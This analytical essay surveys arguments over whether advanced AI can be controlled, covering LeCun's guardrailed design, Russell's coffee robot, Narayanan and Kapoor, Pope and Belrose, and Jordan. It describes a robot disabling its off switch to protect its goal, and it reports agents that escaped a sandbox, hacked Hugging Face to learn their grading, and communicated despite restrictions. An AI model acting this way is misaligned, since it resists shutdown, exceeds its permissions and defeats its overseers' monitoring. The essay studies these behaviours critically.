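The cost module matters most for safety. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes one part of it, the intrinsic cost, as "hard-wired and immutable", so training cannot change it. Another part, the critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost.

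Given a state *s*₀ and an action *a*₀, the world model W predicts the next state, *s*₁ = W(*s*₀, *a*₀), then *s*₂ = W(*s*₁, *a*₁), and so on. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost that keeps some quantity, such as the force on a person, below a fixed limit in every predicted state.

LeCun wants AI systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He contrasts this with fine-tuning, the extra training that developers use to make harmful outputs from language models less likely.

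### A robot fetches coffee

Suppose a household robot has the objective of putting a cup of coffee on a desk as quickly as possible. Its guardrail rules out any plan that would press on a person with more than 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two liters of water. The actor comes up with three plans (the numbers are invented):

| Plan | Predicted time | Greatest predicted force on a person |
|---|---|---|
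| Straight through the doorway, past a child | 14 seconds | 45 newtons |
| Around the table, brushing someone's sleeve | 22 seconds | 5 newtons |
| Wait for the child to leave, then use the doorway | 40 seconds | 0 newtons |

The robot discards the first plan and goes around the table. When it is halfway around, the child runs in front of it. The world model now predicts a force of 30 newtons if the robot keeps going, so the search finds a new plan, which is to stop.

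The system's choice of plan can depend on whether the guardrail is an absolute limit or only a penalty. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), which describes a planner of this general kind, suggests adding penalties or guardrails to the cost function. If each newton above the limit counted as 0.2 seconds of delay, the plan that hits the child would score 14 + 25 × 0.2 = 19 seconds, so the system would choose it over going around the table, which scores 22. LeCun told Thompson that his system "can do nothing else" but meet its objective within its guardrails, so he needs an absolute limit or a penalty too large for any time saved to outweigh.

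Even an absolute limit restricts only the force that the robot predicts. Suppose the actor considers 1,000 plans that would break the limit, and the world model wrongly predicts that 1% of them would stay within it, so ten dangerous plans remain. If rushing past people saves time, the fastest plan left may well be one of those ten, because a search for speed tends to find plans that the model wrongly predicts are safe.

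Early experiments with guardrails that predict consequences have had mixed results. *SafePred* (2026) tested them on AI agents that operate computers and found that they recognized long-term risks better than guardrails that only react, but were still limited by the quality of their reasoning and of the safety policy people had written. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on predictions didn't steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and settings, and the guardrails could make agents finish fewer tasks and cost much more to run. These agents were language models, and *SafePred* also used language models to make the predictions, so the results don't refute LeCun's design, but they do suggest that checking predicted consequences isn't enough by itself to make an agent safe.

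### Why the robot might protect its off switch

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argues that AI will be hard to control because of the objectives it is given. He makes both of the usual arguments, that goals are hard to specify and that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. For example, he notes that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

In 2019, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an essay called *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and Russell argued on Facebook about a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. Russell described the robot in a house where a person might switch it off. If the robot can stop that person, its best plan for getting the reward includes doing so.

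The example above shows why. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and that failing to deliver the coffee is as bad as a delay of 1,000 seconds. Going around the table then has an expected penalty of 0.95 × 22 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 71. Disabling the switch first takes three seconds and reduces the penalty to 25. The limit on force doesn't prevent this, because disabling the switch doesn't require pushing anyone.

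LeCun replied that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He thought only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that engineers could add more safeguards when a machine misbehaved in ways they hadn't foreseen. He compared this to how societies use education and laws to shape what people want.

The reply about delivered coffee is weak, because many useful objectives, such as keeping a power grid running, are never finished. The comparison with laws is better, and it describes how engineers fix most machines. But Russell points out in his book that people have been writing tax laws for thousands of years and the rich still find ways around them. Similarly, if an engineer forbids the robot to touch its switch, the robot may lock the kitchen door with the switch inside. Adding safeguards after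 each failure also works only if people can still add them, and a machine that protects its switch would prevent that.

LeCun now includes more in his proposed guardrails from the start. In August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, and LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, and said systems would also need many simple ones. One example he gave, according to The Decoder, is that a robot mustn't swing its arm near people, particularly when holding a kitchen knife.

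A rule requiring submission to humans would directly address the problem of Russell's robot, if engineers knew how to specify it. Submission can't be measured with a sensor, as force can. The robot would have to recognize what people want, decide whose wishes count when they disagree, and avoid manipulating them to get its way. The hard-wired rule would also have to work with the learned part of the system. If the world model doesn't represent someone lying under a blanket as a person, an immutable rule about people won't protect them.

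LeCun told Thompson that how to design or train the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though "not an infeasible problem either". His claim that human-level AI can be controlled is therefore a prediction that engineers will solve this problem. His phrase "safe by construction" sounds stronger, but it would be accurate only after someone had solved the part that Russell thinks is hardest.

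### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun argues that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with dominance. The Decoder reports him saying that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. In his view, a drive to dominate pushes people up a hierarchy, and that drive varies from person to person. He expects AI to work like a staff of research assistants, some smarter than the scientists they serve, and he told Manyika that "we will still be their boss."

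LeCun is right that a machine could be very intelligent without enjoying power. Hinton's answer, according to Fortune (2025), is that a superintelligent AI would still have a strong desire to survive and gain more control. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Bengio's warning about machines with their own "preservation goals". If these desires are supposed to come with intelligence itself, LeCun could fairly ask why. Russell's robot is a stronger example because its only desire is to deliver coffee. Even without a drive to dominate, it could take control of its off switch because its task was badly specified.

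### Gradual progress and the jet engine

LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive gradually. He told Thompson that his kind of system would first reach the level of "a rat or a cat", which would give engineers time to learn how to make it safe. He also said that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up.

Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries, while AI is barely regulated. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass tests and get official approval, and that chatbots don't have to because the risk of major harm is small. He made the argument more briefly in Seoul in October 2026, saying that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports this and his claim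 that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and rule humanity.

The aviation comparison mixes the risk to each passenger with the risk that any plane crashes. If one flight in ten million crashed and there were 35 million flights a year, each passenger would be very safe, but three or four planes would still crash every year. Aviation can survive and learn from those crashes because each one destroys a single plane. The argument about AI catastrophe concerns a failure that people couldn't recover from, so aviation's long record of learning from accidents is less reassuring about AI than it seems.

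AI is also not advancing in the order that LeCun's reassurance requires. By his own account, it can now prove theorems and pass professional exams but can't do a child's chores, so progress through language models has skipped rat-level and cat-level intelligence. The skills that matter most in stories about losing control are breaking into computers, writing software and persuading people, and a system could become very good at these long before it could load a dishwasher. As Carlsmith stresses, gradual progress can still lead to disaster if developers notice a problem and carry on.

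### If other companies use a different design

Bengio argued in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* that even if we knew how to build a safe superintelligent AI, we would still have to stop others from building dangerous ones. LeCun unintentionally made this worry more pressing when he complained at VivaTech that the AI companies all chase the same benchmarks and poach the same engineers, and that none can risk abandoning language models. If he is right, the companies with the most money are working on systems that he says nobody can make safe by design.

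He is also one of the best-known champions of open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. He told Thompson that open software is safer because more people inspect it, and that the biggest danger from AI, at least in the short term, is a few companies controlling assistants that filter everything people read. Both points deserve weight, but an owner who can edit the program can remove a guardrail even if training cannot change it. In 2019, LeCun answered the worry about a rogue machine by saying that a specialized machine built to stop it would win, given similar computing power. In Seoul he suggested that AI may favor defenders of computer networks, because they have more resources and can share information openly, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). This may be true of computer security, but neither answer depends on objective-driven AI.

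### What he said in October 2026

On October 1, *Fortune* published an interview headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In the article, "zero concerns" describes LeCun's view of the summer's rogue-agent incidents. He said he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction, so the headline misapplied the quotation but matched his opinion.

In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test agents. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what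 they've been asked to do".

LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped the agents. But nobody asked them to hack Hugging Face. They acted as if they wanted a good score, and they found a way to pursue it that their developers hadn't ruled out. If that counts as doing exactly what they were asked, it's a good example of Russell's problem. LeCun also said that many AI laboratories don't understand basic cybersecurity, yet those laboratories would have to build the guardrails for more powerful systems.

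Bengio saw the summer's events very differently. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI and that autonomous agents are the central threat, according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026). He agrees with LeCun that safety requires new designs, and his nonprofit, LawZero, has CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany to build AI that people can trust.

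LeCun thinks warnings like this are themselves harmful. He said in May that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He also told *Fortune* that believers in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, suffer from "paranoia", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "deluded", though neither remark addresses their arguments.

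In Seoul on October 12, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He said that outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. According to 박, he also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. 金融界 reports that he acknowledged at the same event that users can get around a model's restrictions with the right prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can't fully control its behavior. Both statements can be true if fine-tuning prevents most dangerous answers but not all.

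### How much depends on language models staying weak

LeCun therefore argues that future systems will be powerful but that people will be able to control them. He also argues that current systems, though hard to control, are too weak to cause a catastrophe. His proposed design supports only the first argument, because ChatGPT and its rivals don't use it.

LeCun rules out the possibility that language models, or agents built from them, will become dangerous before something replaces them, because he thinks they can't reach human level. In 2025, Thompson suggested to him that his optimism seemed to come partly from his belief that language models would never become all-powerful, and LeCun called this "a correct assessment". His case for safety therefore depends partly on his doubts about language models, so it matters how accurate his predictions about them have been.

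LeCun made his best-known mistake on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. The object moves too, but LeCun said that no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year later. LeCun's premise was also wrong, because people write constantly about trays, carts and spilled drinks, and a model can learn from those sentences what happens to things that rest on other things.

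In lectures in 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to doubt language models. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models now check their work and change course during long chains of reasoning, and LeCun himself says they prove theorems.

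LeCun told Thompson in July 2025 that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each word, so it can't think longer about a hard question. A standard model does spend a fixed amount per word, but it can write thousands of words of working before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 was already doing in 2024. LeCun also said that language models were gaining power "but not by huge amounts", which is the closest he comes to denying that capabilities are advancing. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores over the following 16 months is strong evidence against that claim.

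LeCun's predictions about the physical world have held up better. Robots still can't do the chores he lists, and visual mistakes made up most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam*. If human-level AI has to be as capable in a kitchen as a ten-year-old, he may still be right that language models won't reach that level by themselves.

He has also begun to define LLMs in a way that makes his prediction about them harder to prove wrong. He told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs", and he told Thompson that whatever reaches human level, "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". This is reasonable as terminology. But a system that grows out of today's agents, with search and memory added, could satisfy his prediction and still have no hard-wired guardrails, in which case the safety argument he built on that prediction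 would fail.

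## Researchers who expect steady progress but not loss of control

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, make a case for safety that is meant to hold even if AI keeps improving fast, whereas LeCun's depends partly on language models staying weak. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and were "normal" in their sense because people and institutions shaped their effects. They expect AI to have effects on a similar scale over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

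They describe a future in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today", and they don't claim that progress will stop there. But they reject the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI could far outperform trained people, as it does in chess. They make two testable predictions: AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks more likely to hold, because elections are rare and partly a matter of luck, while the developer of a persuasive chatbot can learn from millions of conversations.

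### Why they expect slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that people often treat as one. A laboratory invents a method, such as the language model. A company uses it to build a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code, an example from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*. Then individuals try the product, and eventually organizations and laws change to suit it. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and a better model does little to speed up the last one.

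Their best evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Institutions have reason to be careful. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

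Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, think this evidence comes from the wrong places. They argue in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive users set the pace. Hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, but doctors began asking ChatGPT on their own, and one study found that 76% had used it for clinical decisions. The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are armies, politicians and the AI companies themselves. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it is ready, including to build the next one.

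Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, citing an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys measured different things, so neither figure refutes the other. The point about AI companies is harder to answer, because they can use a model to help build its successor without waiting for hospitals to change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a self-improving AI would face obstacles outside the laboratory that it couldn't remove by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

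### Misreadings from both sides

Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had predicted that AI's effects would be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so their view did not depend on how good any one model was. "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics," they told readers, adding that their view could be considered skeptical only in the "Silicon Valley bubble".

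A writer who uses Narayanan and Kapoor as an example of capability denial therefore misrepresents their view, as do admirers who cite them as proof that AI has stalled. Alexander's group mostly avoids this mistake. Its members say that the public sees them as the people who think AI will be fast and sees Narayanan and Kapoor as the people who think it will be slow, and that this is "not quite that simple" but close. The two sides do disagree about speed, since the group expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, but both expect AI to improve.

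### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is mostly separate from their argument about slow effects. They say the danger from an AI depends on its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and that a very capable system may have little power. For example, an AI bookkeeper might know how to empty a company's bank account. If its password only lets it read the accounts, and a person has to approve every payment, it can't use that knowledge to take the money. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

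In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Alignment means giving an AI goals that suit people, while control means limiting the damage it can do whatever its goals are. Methods of control include audits before release and monitoring afterward.

A simple calculation shows why they might think so. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of forbidden actions, and an agent has to take three of them to steal something. If the monitor's misses are independent, all three actions go undetected only one time in 1,000. Even a mediocre monitor can therefore provide good protection, assuming that somebody acts on the first alarm and that the agent hasn't learned which actions the monitor tends to miss.

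Events in the summer of 2026 were evidence against the first assumption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out by hacking the systems around their test, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. They used their capability to gain power that nobody had given them. The immediate damage was limited, but researchers later said that warning signs had appeared two months earlier, and OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026).

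In September, Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position. They still think that known methods would have prevented the attack, and that money spent on control is likely to do more good than money spent on alignment. But they now say that controlling AI agents isn't a solved problem, and that control will keep up with capabilities only if companies and governments invest in it. They had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, and they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking.

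They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. This matters because they had written in their 2025 guide that risks, like benefits, appear when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms offers no protection against a model that escapes from the company that made it, or against criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan say in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), another essay for the Knight Institute, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their prediction of slow effects could therefore be entirely correct and still do little to rule out a loss of control.

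### Would control work on something smarter?

Alexander's group agrees that control is worth having while AI is close to human level, but doubts that it would work for long after that. The group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides everyone's enemies into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and not-Mossad. A good password stops ordinary enemies but is useless against Mossad. Intelligence agencies do face enemies like Mossad, so they worry a great deal about whether their own people are loyal. The group thinks anyone facing a hostile superintelligence would have to worry about alignment for the same reason.

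Narayanan and Kapoor reply first that AI won't become that superior to people with good tools, which may include AI. They also argue that problems will become visible early. The agents in the 2026 incidents drew wide publicity and a fierce public reaction while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is a fair point about those incidents, but the record would not include any agent that hid its traces well. Early warnings also help only if companies act on them, and OpenAI was slow to act on the ones it had.

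Kapoor and Narayanan also question claim 6, that losing control could be catastrophic. They think AI-safety researchers assume an endless list of harms a rogue agent might do, and so treat it as inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify particular dangers and build a defense against each, an approach they call resilience. For example, governments could defend against engineered diseases by requiring better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. This would help whether or not the person placing the order had used AI, and it would also help against a rogue agent that needed to order the material.

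It is unclear whether Narayanan and Kapoor are risk skeptics, because they refuse to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They call an AI takeover a speculative risk and compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements could show that the true risk was zero, and eventually did resolve the question. Alexander's group objects that nobody should treat a danger as nonexistent until the measurements are in, and points out that many people dismissed the coronavirus as speculative in early 2020. This is a good objection to ignoring the risk, but it has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to spend money on defenses that would be useful whether or not the danger is real.

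### The view in November 2026

In the latest statement of this position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and write that they "expect AI capabilities to continue improving quickly". They were announcing STABL, a nonprofit that will study what happens between an advance in AI and its effects on society.

Kapoor and colleagues sort opinion by whether a person takes AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing institutions from disruption. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. In their example, AI may well speed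 up drug discovery, but clinical trials, which take years, will then delay the benefits. A defender of existing institutions would only point out this delay, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether trials could be made faster.

They have also become more interested in self-improving AI, which the 2025 essay barely discussed. They plan to measure progress toward it with long, messy research tasks, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers produced by leading AI agents. These results show what AI cannot do yet, and they intend to repeat the tests as models improve.

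### Pope and Belrose's argument that AI is easy to control

AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a more technical argument in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, "a tail risk worth considering", according to Steven Byrnes's 2023 reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope puts the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1% in *The conscience of AI*, an Oregon State University profile of him, and says that many arguments made before real AI existed turned out to be wrong.

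Their case doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. At the time, Pope worried that governments and rich people would be able to buy as much loyal intelligence as they could afford, a concern that makes sense only if AI is capable.

The argument starts from a comparison with people. A parent who catches a child lying can explain, reward or punish, but can't reach into the child's brain and weaken the connections that produced the lie. Developers can do something close to that with a neural network. Write *θ* for all the network's parameters and *L* for a penalty that measures how bad its behavior was. Training then repeats this step:

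*θ*(new) = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

The term ∇*L* gives how much the penalty would rise if each parameter were slightly larger, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. If *L* penalizes lying and raising a parameter would make lying more likely, training lowers that parameter. It does this for billions of parameters at once. Developers can also return a model to an earlier state, run the same test thousands of times with small changes, and alter the activity inside the network while it works, which is a kind of access no employer has to an employee.

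One early response, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), objected that there is a "huge gap" between having a network's parameters and understanding what they do. Pope replied in the discussion of *Quick takes* that the point had almost nothing to do with understanding the network. The training step works even if nobody knows what a single parameter means. Belrose, in the comments on Byrnes's post, denied that the argument required future AI to resemble a language model. It requires only a system that developers can adjust directly, rather than one they have to manage with incentives or instructions.

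These are good answers, but they depend heavily on *L*. Training reduces whatever the penalty measures, so if a model deceives the people or programs that score it, training may reward the deception. *Quick takes* also points out that developers can rehearse a takeover only in simulations, and that they might not get a second chance after a model's first real opportunity: "unfortunately you die if you get it wrong". Pope had a partial reply to the worry that a model might behave well in training just to get through it. He thought training favors the shortest computation that does the job, and that simply doing a task is shorter than starting from a secret goal and working out that doing the task would serve it. This is plausible for simple tasks but less convincing for models that write thousands of words of reasoning before they act, because working out what the tester wants then adds little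 computation.

The incidents of 2026 show that being able to inspect, copy and retrain a neural network isn't enough to make it behave well. OpenAI had that access to its agents, and they still attacked Hugging Face. Pope and Belrose could reply that OpenAI was free to retrain the agents afterward, which no one can do with a human burglar, and that a failure to use a tool properly doesn't show that the tool is weak. The incidents are stronger evidence against a forecast that Pope made in 2023. He thought each OpenAI assistant up to GPT-4 had been more reliably well behaved than the last, and he saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse. But those assistants mostly answered one question at a time, and an agent that works for days with access to a computer has far more opportunities to break a rule.

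Pope didn't count jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules, as evidence against him. In his view, the chatbot is still under control, but the user now controls it. That is reasonable, though it makes "easy to control" less comforting than it first appears. His argument also doesn't apply to the Hugging Face case, where no outsider was steering the agents.

### Jordan on science fiction and bad engineering

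Michael I. Jordan is harder to classify. He is a pioneer of machine learning and an emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. In October 2026 he told the newspaper *Libération* that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term", according to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. When the interviewer suggested that he found the concept absurd, he said he wouldn't go that far. He has objected to the term "artificial intelligence" since at least 2019 because he expected it to cause hysteria.

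In the interview, Jordan neither denies that AI tools are improving nor predicts that they will continue to. He calls it a positive development that many companies are starting to use them. His doubts are about who will make money. He thinks a personal assistant that manages your shopping can't justify the industry's spending, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could collapse if their customers switch to Chinese models that they can run themselves. This forecast assumes that the technology works, though a journalist in a hurry might classify it as "fake and sucks", because Jordan expects customers to switch on the grounds that the Chinese models are good enough.

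His rejection of superintelligence has roots in a paper he co-wrote, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which says that the industry's dominant vision mistakes intelligence for something autonomous when it is "social and relational". If people achieve most things through markets, laboratories and governments, comparing a single machine with a single person is a poor way to predict which will end up with more power.

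Jordan also rejects every step of an argument he attributes to Geoffrey Hinton. In Jordan's telling, Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. He thinks we could then make any number of copies and pool what they learn, which would lead to exponential growth and so to superintelligence. Jordan may be right about the brain and about exponential growth, but software is easy to copy, and the OpenAI agents were already passing messages to one another. If AI systems can cooperate in large numbers, a social theory of intelligence doesn't obviously favor people either.

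Alexander's group answers the objection that superintelligence is too confused an idea to worry about by citing a partly joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. The paper uses the same kind of reasoning to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person, since size is hard to define and could mean height, weight or volume. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Similarly, "more intelligent" may have a clear meaning when the difference is large, even if it has no exact meaning when the difference is small. Jordan could accept this and still doubt that anyone will build such a machine, but that would be a forecast, and he would need more evidence for it than a genre label.

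He is more persuasive about the incidents. He blames "bad engineering practices" and says that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair, since engineers do set off explosives in blast chambers to measure them, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability inside what it thought was a sealed environment. But a chamber that doesn't contain the explosion is badly engineered, and OpenAI's admission that it responded too slowly also supports him.

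But bad engineering doesn't make catastrophe less likely unless there is reason to expect the engineering to improve. Carlsmith's argument already allows for competitive pressure, and Jordan describes the same pressure when he says that Silicon Valley companies run such experiments because they tell themselves the Chinese must be doing it too. He dismisses calls for a slowdown as theater by companies that want to control their own regulation. He may be right, but then the discipline he admires in chemical engineering will have to come from outside those companies. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest making AI companies legally liable for what their agents do.

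### Which claims they reject

| | AI is capable and improving (1 and 2) | It will reach human level or more (3) | It will be hard to control (5) | Losing control could be catastrophic (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Accept | Expect far more advanced AI, but reject superintelligence | Reject, provided that companies and governments invest in control | Doubt that it follows in general, and want a defense against each danger |
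| Pope and Belrose | Accept | Their argument allows for it | Reject | Their argument doesn't depend on this |
| Jordan | Doesn't deny it | Rejects superintelligence as science fiction | Blames failures so far on bad engineering | Calls the fear of extinction science fiction |

None of them relies much on claim 4, which is about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society, but they give no date for any level of capability.

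Jordan's position doesn't fully explain how people will control very capable AI. Dismissing superintelligence doesn't remove the need for an explanation, because Claim 3 requires only human-level AI and Carlsmith's argument doesn't require superintelligence either. Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation, and so do Pope and Belrose. Jordan's remarks about chemical engineering are the beginning of one.

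## Critics concerned with harms already happening

Many of AI's critics focus on the harm existing systems already do to people, and so say little about whether people could control a very capable machine. Their best-known organization is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that Timnit Gebru founded after Google fired her. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper contributed to her firing, according to Fortune (2023). DAIR's director of research, Alex Hanna, is a sociologist who also came from Google's Ethical AI team. Benjamin Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* groups Gebru with Emily Bender and with Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin. Riley also quotes DAIR's view that AI can be beneficial if diverse people take part in building it, so the group does not oppose AI itself.

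Critics like these hold that the damage a system does depends less on how capable it is than on who uses it, whom they use it on, and whether those people can object. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* puts the responsibility on "people and corporations deploying automated systems".

Birhane's work concerns what such systems learn. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) quotes her as saying that data science mistakes the dominant view for a "God's eye view". Suppose a company that used to turn women away trains a program on its past hiring decisions. The program may predict those decisions almost perfectly, and the company will then turn women away faster and feel more justified in doing so. Bender also quotes the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who argues that errors do the most damage when the people who endure them have no power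 to complain.

### A false match and a realistic fake

Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), describe harm from systems that fail and from systems that do what their users want. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. A facial recognition search of 49 million photos had wrongly matched his driver's license to a frame of surveillance video from a theft. The detectives didn't acknowledge the mistake until Williams held the printed frame next to his face. In February 2023, another false match led police to arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for stealing a car. The thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Police held her for eleven hours, and she began to have contractions. Williams and Woodruff are Black, like most people known to have been falsely matched.

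Such searches are risky because even a low error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches one innocent face in a million (an invented figure). A search of 49 million photos would then produce about 49 false matches. If the software became 100 times more accurate, a search would still have a nearly 40% chance of producing at least one false match. If the thief's photo wasn't in the database, every match would be false. Better software would therefore have made Williams's arrest less likely, but so would a detective who compared the two pictures first, so these critics blame the police as well as the software.

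Bender and Hanna describe harm from AI systems that work, such as apps that "undress" the person in a photograph. High school students use them to make fake pornography of their classmates, and 99% of such fakes depict women. Even a clumsy fake can humiliate someone, but a realistic one is worse, so this harm grows as image generators improve.

Surveillance can also become more harmful as it becomes more accurate. In a 2023 article for Scientific American, Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests beside "an expanding surveillance dragnet". Perfectly accurate facial recognition would end false matches, but it would also let a government identify everyone at a demonstration. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna object that the Gospel, a system the Israeli military used to choose targets in Gaza, greatly expanded the number of possible targets, including residential towers where a single member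 of Hamas might live. That objection would still apply if the system never misidentified a building.

These critics can worry about AI without denying that it is capable, and some of their worries, such as realistic fakes, make sense only if it is. Gary Marcus's point that a stupid AI can be dangerous applies to the false arrests but not to the fakes.

### The statement of March 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including Elon Musk. It opened by stating that extensive research had shown that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and its first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots".

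Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell quickly published a reply, which Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes at length. Bender added on Twitter that the risks had never been about "too powerful A.I." This was fair as a complaint about the footnote, because their paper concerned the costs, data and misleading output of language models from 2020, which nobody would have called human-competitive. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing people means only that "they're endorsing that sentence", but they didn't endorse the sentence, which was about human-competitive AI.

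The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and wrote that "it is indeed time to act". Their reply combines three claims that people often run together:

1. **Seriousness.** AI companies exploit people, concentrate power and increase inequality now.
2. **Priority.** These practices should be the focus of concern, ahead of imagined "powerful digital minds".
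3. **Distraction.** Talk of an AI apocalypse draws attention away from present harms, or serves the companies.

A person can accept any one of these claims without the others. Someone who campaigns against facial recognition may have no opinion about extinction, and someone who thinks catastrophe is likely may still believe that executives exploit the fear of it.

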